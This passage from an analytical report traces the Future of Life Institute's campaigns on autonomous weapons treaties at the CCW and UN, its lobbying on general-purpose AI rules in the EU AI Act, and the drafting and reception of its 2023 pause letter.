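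US officials similarly hold that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses on the battlefield if armed forces follow international law and keep them "within a responsible human chain of command and control", according to Arms Control Today's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, which makes military drones, argued at a panel described in Digital Watch's *Pre 10* that commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates and can delegate them to machines in the same way.

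The comparison with a subordinate is weak in one respect, because a court can try a soldier who kills a prisoner but cannot try a drone, and the commander may not have been able to foresee what the drone would do. Human rights groups also fear that a machine would fail to recognize a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC wants a treaty partly to clarify existing law, because it says states can otherwise interpret the general rules differently.

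The argument that existing law is enough is strongest against the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, since using a weapon whose effects nobody can control is already largely illegal. It is much weaker against the proposed ban on weapons that target people, because soldiers are lawful targets and no general rule requires a person to choose each one. FLI and the Red Cross want to change the law for moral as well as legal reasons, so showing that current law is clear would not resolve the disagreement.

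### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The main forum for these talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its members add rules for particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, in separate agreements called protocols. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Key Forums Shaping the Global Debate on Autonomous Weapons* (2025) points out that the members have not agreed on a new protocol since 2003.

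The members decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and began talks the following year. In April 2018, 26 states supported a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States refused to negotiate new law. In 2019 the members adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles, which included human control. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the slow progress on the consensus rule, the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to the participation of outside groups.

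The UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, makes most decisions by simple majority and decides important questions of peace and security by a two-thirds majority. No state has a veto. The Assembly can therefore open treaty negotiations even if the major military powers object, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which FLI supported. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that one.

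Campaigners hope that a treaty will also create a stigma that restrains states outside it, but stigma has limits too. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* noted that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia.

The UN General Assembly first passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Every member state can vote on such a resolution twice, first in the Assembly's disarmament committee and then, usually in December, in the full Assembly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the full Assembly's votes for 2023 and 2024. FLI's figures for those years differ and are almost certainly from the committee. The 2025 figure from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is probably from the committee too.

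| Year | Committee vote | Full Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
| 2025 | 156 for | – |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | – |

Support in the committee has hardly changed since 2023, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 states requested a report from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. In 2024 they agreed to hold informal consultations in New York the following year, but they did not open negotiations, because the United States and a few others strongly objected. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations. Five states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

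Four of those five also opposed a broader resolution on military AI in 2025, while Belarus abstained. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

### The 2026 review conference

Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called for a treaty by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported their first joint appeal, and they issued another in August 2026. The CCW's members were due to hold their five-yearly review conference that November, so campaigners treated it as the main chance to open negotiations before the deadline.

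On 4 September the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a report on its three years of work. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced that 128 states had agreed. This gave supporters of a treaty an agreed basis for negotiations.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, with the final session running into the next morning, but did not produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States also did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Ukraine, which is fighting with increasingly autonomous drones, was among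 the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

Instead, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument", which could be either a binding protocol or a voluntary declaration, and to recommend which it should be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained that, after 13 years of discussion, the mandate did not set out a clear path to binding rules.

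The decision is a modest advance because the group must now write something by a deadline. But the consensus rule still applies, so in 2028 Russia or the United States can again refuse to make the result binding.

Supporters of a treaty can get around this by taking the matter to the General Assembly or by using a provision of the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, under which a majority of the convention's members can call a negotiating conference. However, that majority would still have to persuade the opponents to accept the result.

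### FLI's part in the diplomacy

FLI has taken part in the Geneva talks since at least 2017, when it helped show the first film there. In August 2018 an FLI representative addressed the delegates on behalf of nearly 4,000 researchers and asked them to move toward negotiations, as the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018) records. The meeting reached no conclusions.

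Since then FLI has produced material that a small foreign ministry could use. Its guide for diplomats covers the main arguments, states' positions and the history of the talks. Its public database, Autonomous Weapons Watch, lists land, sea and air weapons that companies are developing or selling. It also publishes a monthly newsletter. Diplomats who cover many subjects may well find this material helpful, but FLI has not shown how many use it or whether it has changed any state's position.

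FLI has also tried to influence where the negotiations take place. At a conference in Vienna in 2024, Aguirre called the CCW process "a dead end" because states such as Russia could block any serious measure, and said that the General Assembly should negotiate a treaty instead. FLI took a more flexible approach in September 2026, when it cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group FLI has also funded. According to FLI's summary, ministers and UN officials at the forum called for negotiations to begin at the CCW's review conference.

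Supporting the CCW made sense in 2026 because the expert group had just agreed on a report and the major powers were all members. But Russia's conduct in November fitted Aguirre's earlier warning.

Much of the rest of the diplomacy did not depend on FLI. In 2023 Latin American and Caribbean states issued declarations in favor of a treaty, and West African states later did the same. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* credits the governments that hosted the regional meetings. FLI's guide to the main international forums does not mention these meetings.

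Stop Killer Robots, which human rights and disarmament groups launched in April 2013, is also older than FLI. In 2018 FLI described the coalition as "not affiliated with FLI" and encouraged readers to donate to it. The ICRC has a different kind of influence because governments have given it a formal role under the Geneva Conventions. FLI contributed well-known AI researchers and, through its films, a much larger audience than most disarmament campaigns reach.

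### The spread of the weapons

Diplomats have made slow progress while armies and companies have moved quickly. Daily Sabah's *UN, Red Cross demand urgent rules to limit autonomous weapons* summarized an August 2026 *New York Times* report on a Russian drone attack in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. Drone experts, military commanders and forensic evidence indicated that people had programmed the drone but that it had probably chosen its own target. The *Times* described it as the first such case.

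Others were more cautious. Reuters wrote the next day that armies already used fully autonomous systems, such as anti-missile defenses on warships, but that nobody was known to have used them against people. Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm any use of the weapons they wanted to regulate. Many drones in Ukraine use AI but leave the decision to attack to a person, and investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person approved the attack.

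FLI's heading "slaughterbots are here" therefore goes further than the confirmed evidence. FLI uses "slaughterbots" as another name for autonomous weapons but defines the word more narrowly, as weapons that use AI to find and kill people. Autonomous weapons in the broad sense have been in service for years. The Zaporizhzhia report suggests that weapons of the narrower kind may now be in use too, but it is only one probable case.

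The Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion for autonomous weapons for fiscal year 2027, according to Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'*, an increase of about 24,000% from an earlier figure of only about $230 million. The request was more than a thousand times FLI's total spending in 2025. US officials had concluded that their combat drone program lagged behind China's, and the defense company Anduril had begun making self-flying drones in Ohio three months ahead of schedule.

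FLI's campaign hasn't stopped the arms race that the 2015 letter warned about. Its effect on the diplomacy is harder to judge. FLI did not start the UN talks, which began before the letter, and states' support in the committee was no higher in 2026 than in 2023. The number of states that want a treaty has grown considerably since 2018, and Human Rights Watch (2025) put it at more than 120, although many of them want a mixture of bans and rules rather than the full ban that 26 states supported in 2018. FLI may have contributed to that growth, but so did the coalition, the ICRC, Guterres and governments such as Austria's, and the war in Ukraine gave states another reason to pay attention.

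## Lobbying on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

FLI lobbied on the AI Act, the binding law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024, from the first draft onward. Its main demand was that the act cover general-purpose AI (GPAI), the act's term for models that can serve many different tasks, such as large language models. The first draft had no specific rules for such models, but the adopted act has a chapter on them.

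### The gap in the first draft

The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and left most other uses alone. A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had specified. A large language model can write poems, summarize contracts or rank job applicants, so it has no single intended purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) likened regulating such systems through the act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

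Suppose a firm with ten employees sells a recruitment tool that sends each job application to another company's large language model for scoring. The draft classed recruitment as a high-risk use, so it would have required the firm to manage the tool's risks, document how it worked, show that it was accurate and check the quality of the data behind it. But the firm did not train the model and cannot see the training data. If the model gives lower scores to applicants with Muslim names, the firm may notice the pattern in tests but has few ways to correct the cause. The model's maker could correct it, but would have had no duties under the draft because it had never offered the model for recruitment.

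FLI published its first response, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, in August 2021. One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims with violence, according to a reader's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*.

In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Future of Life Institute argued that leaving general-purpose systems out of the act would put the whole burden of compliance on the firms that built on them. Small firms might find compliance too expensive or even technically impossible, and business would shift further toward the large developers. FLI credited this central argument to ALLAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI. It added that a single flaw in a widely used model could affect hundreds of products.

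This argument suited EU policymakers because it presented rules for large, mostly American companies as protection for small European ones. The paper's examples of harm included biased text, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

FLI also proposed legal wording that would require developers of general-purpose systems to meet the act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give users safety information and register their systems. Before a system went on sale, an accredited outside organization (a "notified body" in EU law) would check the developer's quality management and technical documents. The small firm would still be responsible for how its recruitment tool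 used the scores, but the model's developer would share the work of complying with the act.

Technology companies objected. In a document sent to commissioners' offices in summer 2022, which TIME quoted, Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and said they were not high-risk in themselves. That September BSA, a software industry group, published a letter opposing a Council draft that would have applied most of the act's requirements to these systems regardless of risk.

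The industry had reason to object that the proposed definitions were too broad. Mozilla (2022), which also wanted developers to carry more of the burden, warned that the definitions would cover many ordinary pre-trained models, such as object detectors sold through cloud services. A developer also cannot foresee every use of its model, but only the developer knows how it trained the model, which is a good reason to give it the duties that depend on that knowledge.

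### The Council and the Parliament

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament. Each adopts a position, and then they negotiate the final text with the Commission.

In late 2021 the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council, added an article that would have kept general-purpose systems outside the act until someone gave them a regulated use. France, which chaired the Council next, proposed much wider coverage in May 2022, the same month FLI published its detailed paper. The New Statesman reported that influential members of the Parliament found the French plan too weak, while industry groups said it went too far.

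The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how they would work. Its definition used almost the same list of example functions as FLI's, including translation and question answering. However, the Council covered systems that a provider intended to perform such functions, while FLI's wording covered any system able to perform them.

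The Council also exempted providers that had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The maker of the model in the recruitment example might have escaped its duties by adding a sentence that forbade use in hiring. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, concluded that industry had succeeded in getting both the Council and the Parliament to postpone the question.

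In March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of the Parliament that month, the most of any month that year.

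The Parliament dropped the automatic high-risk label before it adopted its position in June. Its new Article 28b instead set rules for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their makers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

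FLI welcomed Article 28b but wanted its duties to apply to all general-purpose systems. Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper* that a developer might otherwise avoid the stricter category by stopping small European firms from building on its model. They also asked negotiators to delete the Council's exemption and to require outside assessment instead of the Council's self-assessment.

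Brakel and Uuk's main new proposal, borrowed from banking, was for developers to carry out "know your customer" checks. Developers would ask business customers how they planned to use a model and check later whether they had kept to that plan. A developer that found a risk could restrict the customer's access. The checks would have caught a recruitment tool that broke the model's terms of use, but they would also have given large developers more power over smaller firms. Brakel and Uuk recognized this problem and proposed that developers should not gain competitively useful information from the checks.

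### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering several tiers of rules. The strictest, possibly including independent audits, would apply to "very capable foundation models". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft argued for rules on the most capable models only, while Google asked the negotiators to reject the extra tier.

France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The French government hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up that had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, claimed that the planned rules would effectively ban European large language models. Germany had a similar interest in Aleph Alpha, which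 was developing models there.

The three governments preferred codes of conduct and model cards, short documents in which developers describe their own models. FLI responded in November with *Protect the EU AI Act*. Supporters of an exemption had compared a model to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop people from misusing it. FLI replied that companies sell access to their models as products, and that choices made in training affect the safety of everything built on them. *Protect the EU AI Act* also argued that companies can ignore a voluntary code, citing X (formerly Twitter), which had left the EU's code on disinformation. It added that model cards were already common and that nobody independent checked them.

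The reply dealt well with the claim that only applications need rules. It contained less about cost, which was the main worry of governments with young AI companies to protect. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023.

The table compares FLI's requests with the three texts.

| Issue | FLI's request | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final act, 2024 |
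|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All general-purpose systems, with the same duties | General-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses | Foundation models, with more duties for generative ones | All general-purpose models, with more duties for the most advanced |
| Outside assessment before sale | Required | Self-assessment | Some involvement of independent experts | Not required |
| Exemption for makers that exclude high-risk uses | None | Yes | None for foundation models | None from the duties on models |
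| Customer checks | Required | No | No | No |
| EU oversight | New independent agency | Board of national representatives | AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission |

### The rules the EU adopted

The act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. FLI had objected to the Parliament's definition because it required training on "broad data at scale", which might exclude models trained in simulated environments. The final definition mentions large-scale training data only as an example.

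All providers of general-purpose AI models must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

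A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model and protect it against cyberattacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes these as additional duties for the most advanced models.

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications). By a common rule of thumb, the training total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,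 just over the threshold. The same model trained on half as much text would fall below it.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Because the threshold measures the computation used in training, it can miss a smaller model that is just as capable. The act therefore lets the Commission designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

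The act partly helps the firm with the recruitment tool, which can now get documents about the model's capabilities and limits but must still meet the high-risk duties for its own product. If the model is below the threshold, the act does not require its maker to test it for bias against job applicants, a test that FLI's 2022 wording probably would have required.

### FLI's Brussels operation

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the Commission published its draft of the Act. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, had joined in May to lead the European work, and the team had three members by late 2022, according to a NEWS.am summary of a Politico article. FLI registered as a lobbyist with the German parliament in January 2022.

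FLI declared a lobbying budget of €446,619 for 2024 in the EU's lobbying register, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, which checked the entry in March 2026. The declaration was voluntary, because the register no longer requires noncommercial organizations to state a budget (LobbyFacts, *The Future Society*, 2024). The money covered salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, and was about 5% of FLI's 2024 spending excluding grants. Six people lobbied for FLI, doing the equivalent of 3.25 full-time jobs.

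Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies. That is about 78 times FLI's 2024 figure, and the average per company is about 16 times that figure. The companies' spending also covered lobbying on many other laws, including those on competition and online platforms, so the gap on AI alone was probably smaller.

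The companies also had better access. Senior Commission officials disclosed 97 meetings on AI in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

FLI partly made up for this by working with other groups and publishing useful information. In October 2022 it published an open letter in which ten civil society groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked that developers be given duties that apply before their systems reach the market. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes the letter's argument that responsibility should depend on each company's control, resources and capabilities.

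FLI also runs a website with the full text of the act and a tool that helps companies find out which duties apply to them, both described on its *EU AI Act* page. Risto Uuk, who worked on FLI's EU policy papers, writes a newsletter on the act every two weeks. The site serves companies and officials who may have no interest in FLI's other campaigns, and it has also carried FLI's lobbying papers. FLI could therefore reach people working on the law without getting a meeting, though nobody has shown that the site changed a legislator's vote.

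### Whether FLI secured the rules

The best evidence for FLI's influence comes from 2021 and 2022. FLI published its first position paper before the Council had any article on general-purpose AI. According to a summary of Politico's reporting, Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to FLI by late 2022. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise, though he thought they sometimes worried too much about technology.

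Voss, Zenner's employer, is also the closest documented link between FLI and a legislative text. FLI's May 2022 paper noted that he had suggested a version of its recommendation in a draft opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, but it did not claim that he had taken the idea from FLI. He later opposed the stricter proposal of March 2023, so his support for covering general-purpose AI systems had limits.

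OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to be the reason the Council covered general-purpose AI. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Gabriele Mazzini, the act's main drafter at the Commission, has said that the Council was then a week from finalizing its draft. The industry letter against broad coverage was already more than two months old. Supporters of regulation had already persuaded governments to include these systems, but only with a generous exemption and with the details left for later.

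ChatGPT probably did much more to strengthen the rules. Mazzini said the sudden attention to general-purpose AI created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". The Parliament wrote Article 28b during those months, and FLI's pause letter of March 2023 added to the alarm. If millions of people had not tried ChatGPT, the Parliament might have found it much harder to resist three of the EU's largest governments.

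FLI was one of many advocates. ALLAI supplied the argument about small firms. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, and its partners published a brief with more than 50 signatories, announced in *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. The European Digital SME Alliance, which speaks for 45,000 businesses, warned against overburdening companies that build on other firms' models. FLI had funded The Future Society's advocacy on the act, so some of this support was not independent of FLI.

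Most of the requests that succeeded were ones FLI shared with these allies, such as including general-purpose models in the Act and requiring developers to give information to the firms that use them. FLI's more distinctive requests, including certification by outside bodies and customer checks, failed. The copyright duties came from the Parliament. FLI did not propose a computing threshold in its 2022 and 2023 papers. The US government had already used one, of 10^26 operations, in an executive order of October 2023.

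FLI can fairly claim to have helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda early, but the evidence does not show that it won the final rules. Records that might show who persuaded whom in 2023 are scarce, partly because the last negotiations took place in secret. The Commission's disclosure rules for lobbyists' meetings also covered only about 400 officials until January 2025, when it extended them to about 1,500 (Euronews, 2025).

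Another objection came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which argued that talk of existential risk had helped large technology companies by giving them access to politicians and distracting attention from present harms. This criticism fits FLI's papers on the act poorly, since they discussed bias, disinformation and costs for small firms at length, and called for binding duties that the companies opposed.

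### The code of practice, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The act states its duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice explaining how companies could meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding. In June 2024, FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU-KI-Gesetz* (German Bundestag, 2024), gave its aim only as regulating general-purpose models. A year later, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (German Bundestag, 2025) recorded a narrower aim, which was to have the code require testing by qualified, independent third parties, a requirement FLI had failed to get into the act.

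The institute got part of what it wanted. Under the final code, published in July 2025, signatories must bring in outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look early and cannot find anyone qualified. Before the code was final, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that companies had privileged access to the drafting and had weakened the text. Meta still refused to sign the final version, while Google signed after publicly doubting that it would.

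On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three years earlier FLI had warned that without strong central enforcement the act could become a "paper tiger". It had asked for an independent agency that would be told about planned releases in advance and give approved researchers access to models. Instead, the AI Office enforces the rules. It is part of the Commission, which has to balance enforcement with promoting Europe's AI industry. In November 2024 FLI submitted feedback on the scientific panel that can alert the office to dangerous models.

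A law amending the act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its most important change was to delay the rules for high-risk uses, whereas FLI's main European demands had concerned the duties on models. FLI's entry of 30 June 2026 in the German Bundestag's lobbying register no longer listed any aim for the AI Act. The only specific project it listed was a treaty on autonomous weapons, and FLI declared no lobbying expenses in Germany for 2025. The entry covers only contacts with German politicians, so FLI may have kept working on the act in Brussels.

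The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Recruitment tools fall under the earlier date, so the small firm in the example has until December 2027 to comply, while a company that released a new general-purpose model in August 2025 has had duties since then. The Commission's first draft would have regulated the small firm but not the company that made the model.

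## The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, while its Brussels staff argued over legal definitions, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. No company agreed, but the letter became FLI's best-known work, partly because its signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several leading AI researchers.

### Drafting and signatures

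FLI's staff wrote the text. They consulted the heads of several AI nonprofits, Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, computing's top prize. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signers learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark said Musk had no role in drafting it.

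FLI released the letter when public interest in AI was unusually high. By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT (Murray, 2023). In February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife, and the company's chief executive announced that "a race starts today". OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model yet, on 14 March. Tegmark later explained the timing in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He believed that many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites, and he wanted them to feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

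FLI privately approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry "weeks" before publishing the letter, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two MIT students who interviewed some of the signers. The letter names GPT-4, though, so nobody can have had the final version for much more than two weeks before it appeared.

The copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued in May lists the most prominent signers. They include all five FLI directors and leaders of two groups that FLI has funded, The Future Society and the Center for Humane Technology. Many of the others were academics with no obvious connection to FLI.

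The letter is dated 22 March, but most people first saw it about a week later, after someone broke FLI's embargo and shared it on social media before FLI was ready. People used the signing form to add false names, including those of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, as Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported. FLI removed the false names and stopped displaying new signatures until it had checked each one. It told Vice that it had verified all signers "through direct communication", although in its FAQ it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

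The fake signatures on the letter were FLI's second public vetting failure in three months, after the Nya Dagbladet offer. This failure was less serious, because FLI corrected the list within days and the real signers were prominent enough to give the letter credibility. But it gave reporters an easy reason to doubt the other signatures.

The published totals differ for a related reason. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, and FLI's count reached 27,565 on 5 May. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 later that month, but in September FLI claimed only "more than 30,000". The figure of 50,000 probably included names that FLI had not checked.

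### What FLI asked for

The letter's central request was for all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling and improving existing products, including GPT-4, and most AI research would continue.

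During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance with them. A system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

The case for a pause rested largely on how little developers understood about their own models. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, one of the first researchers to test GPT-4 at length, whether the model had developed internal goals that guided its answers. Bubeck said, "We have no idea."

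If that was the state of knowledge, six months was too short to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a more powerful model was safe. The laboratories would have had to resume without meeting the standard or extend the pause indefinitely. The letter allowed for either by asking for a pause of "at least" six months. Three weeks later, FLI leaned toward the longer pause in a policy paper that described its request as a pause "until" adequate safety rules were in place. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* notes that FLI's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence stated the conditions for lifting the ban.

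That policy paper, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), was for governments, and FLI meant it to be useful whether or not the companies paused. It contained seven recommendations:

- compulsory audits and certification by outside bodies before developers release high-risk systems
- control of access to large amounts of computing power
- national AI agencies
- legal liability for harm caused by AI
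- measures to prevent and trace leaks of models
- more public money for technical safety research
- standards for identifying AI-generated content

The proposals on computing power went furthest. A company would have to complete a detailed risk assessment before using enough specialized chips to train a very large model. Governments would monitor data centers, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorized training.

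FLI also wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. If the harm came from another company's product that the developer had authorized, the victim could claim the full amount from either company.

Most of these demands would have made sense without a pause. FLI was already asking for outside assessment in Brussels, and the paper suggested that other countries adapt the EU's planned system of assessments. The paper also criticized the US government's voluntary risk framework because a company could follow it and still "accept" a risk to the public. The letter gave these fairly technical demands a much larger audience.

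### What the signers meant

Many signers did not expect a pause, and some did not want one. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed and then wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea". Two weeks later, FLI quoted him in its policy paper urging everyone to "take a pause for the good of everyone". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, said the letter was imperfect "but the spirit is right".

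Bengio supported the pause itself. At a press conference the day after publication, he said governments needed the time to understand and audit AI systems. His main concerns that day were political: the concentration of power and tools that could destabilize democracy. Musk's reasons are harder to establish from the coverage because he did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Struckman and Kupiec provide the best evidence about the less famous signers. They emailed 143 people: the first hundred signers whose email addresses were public, and nearly all the early signers from MIT. Thirty-seven replied, about a quarter, and 21 of those gave interviews. Struckman and Kupiec were students who wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer-reviewed. Signers with the most to say, or with reservations to explain, may also have been more likely to reply. The results therefore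 can't be used to estimate percentages for all signers, but they do show how little a signature could reveal about a signer's views.

Almost nobody in the sample had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies.

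The signatories all signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to reach regulators or the public. They agreed on little else. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that did not restrict research. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if the risk of extinction was even 1%.

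FLI acknowledged that not everyone who signed the letter agreed with it "a hundred percent". Signing an imperfect letter to draw attention to a problem is common and reasonable. The number of signatures was therefore evidence of widespread concern about the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that experts supported a pause or feared extinction.

Tegmark said in September that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and that his key goal had been to legitimize the discussion. In the spring, FLI's FAQ had called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope". The two statements are compatible, since people can hope for something they do not expect, but a reader of the letter could not have known that its leading advocate did not expect its main request to be met.

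### Present harms and speculative ones

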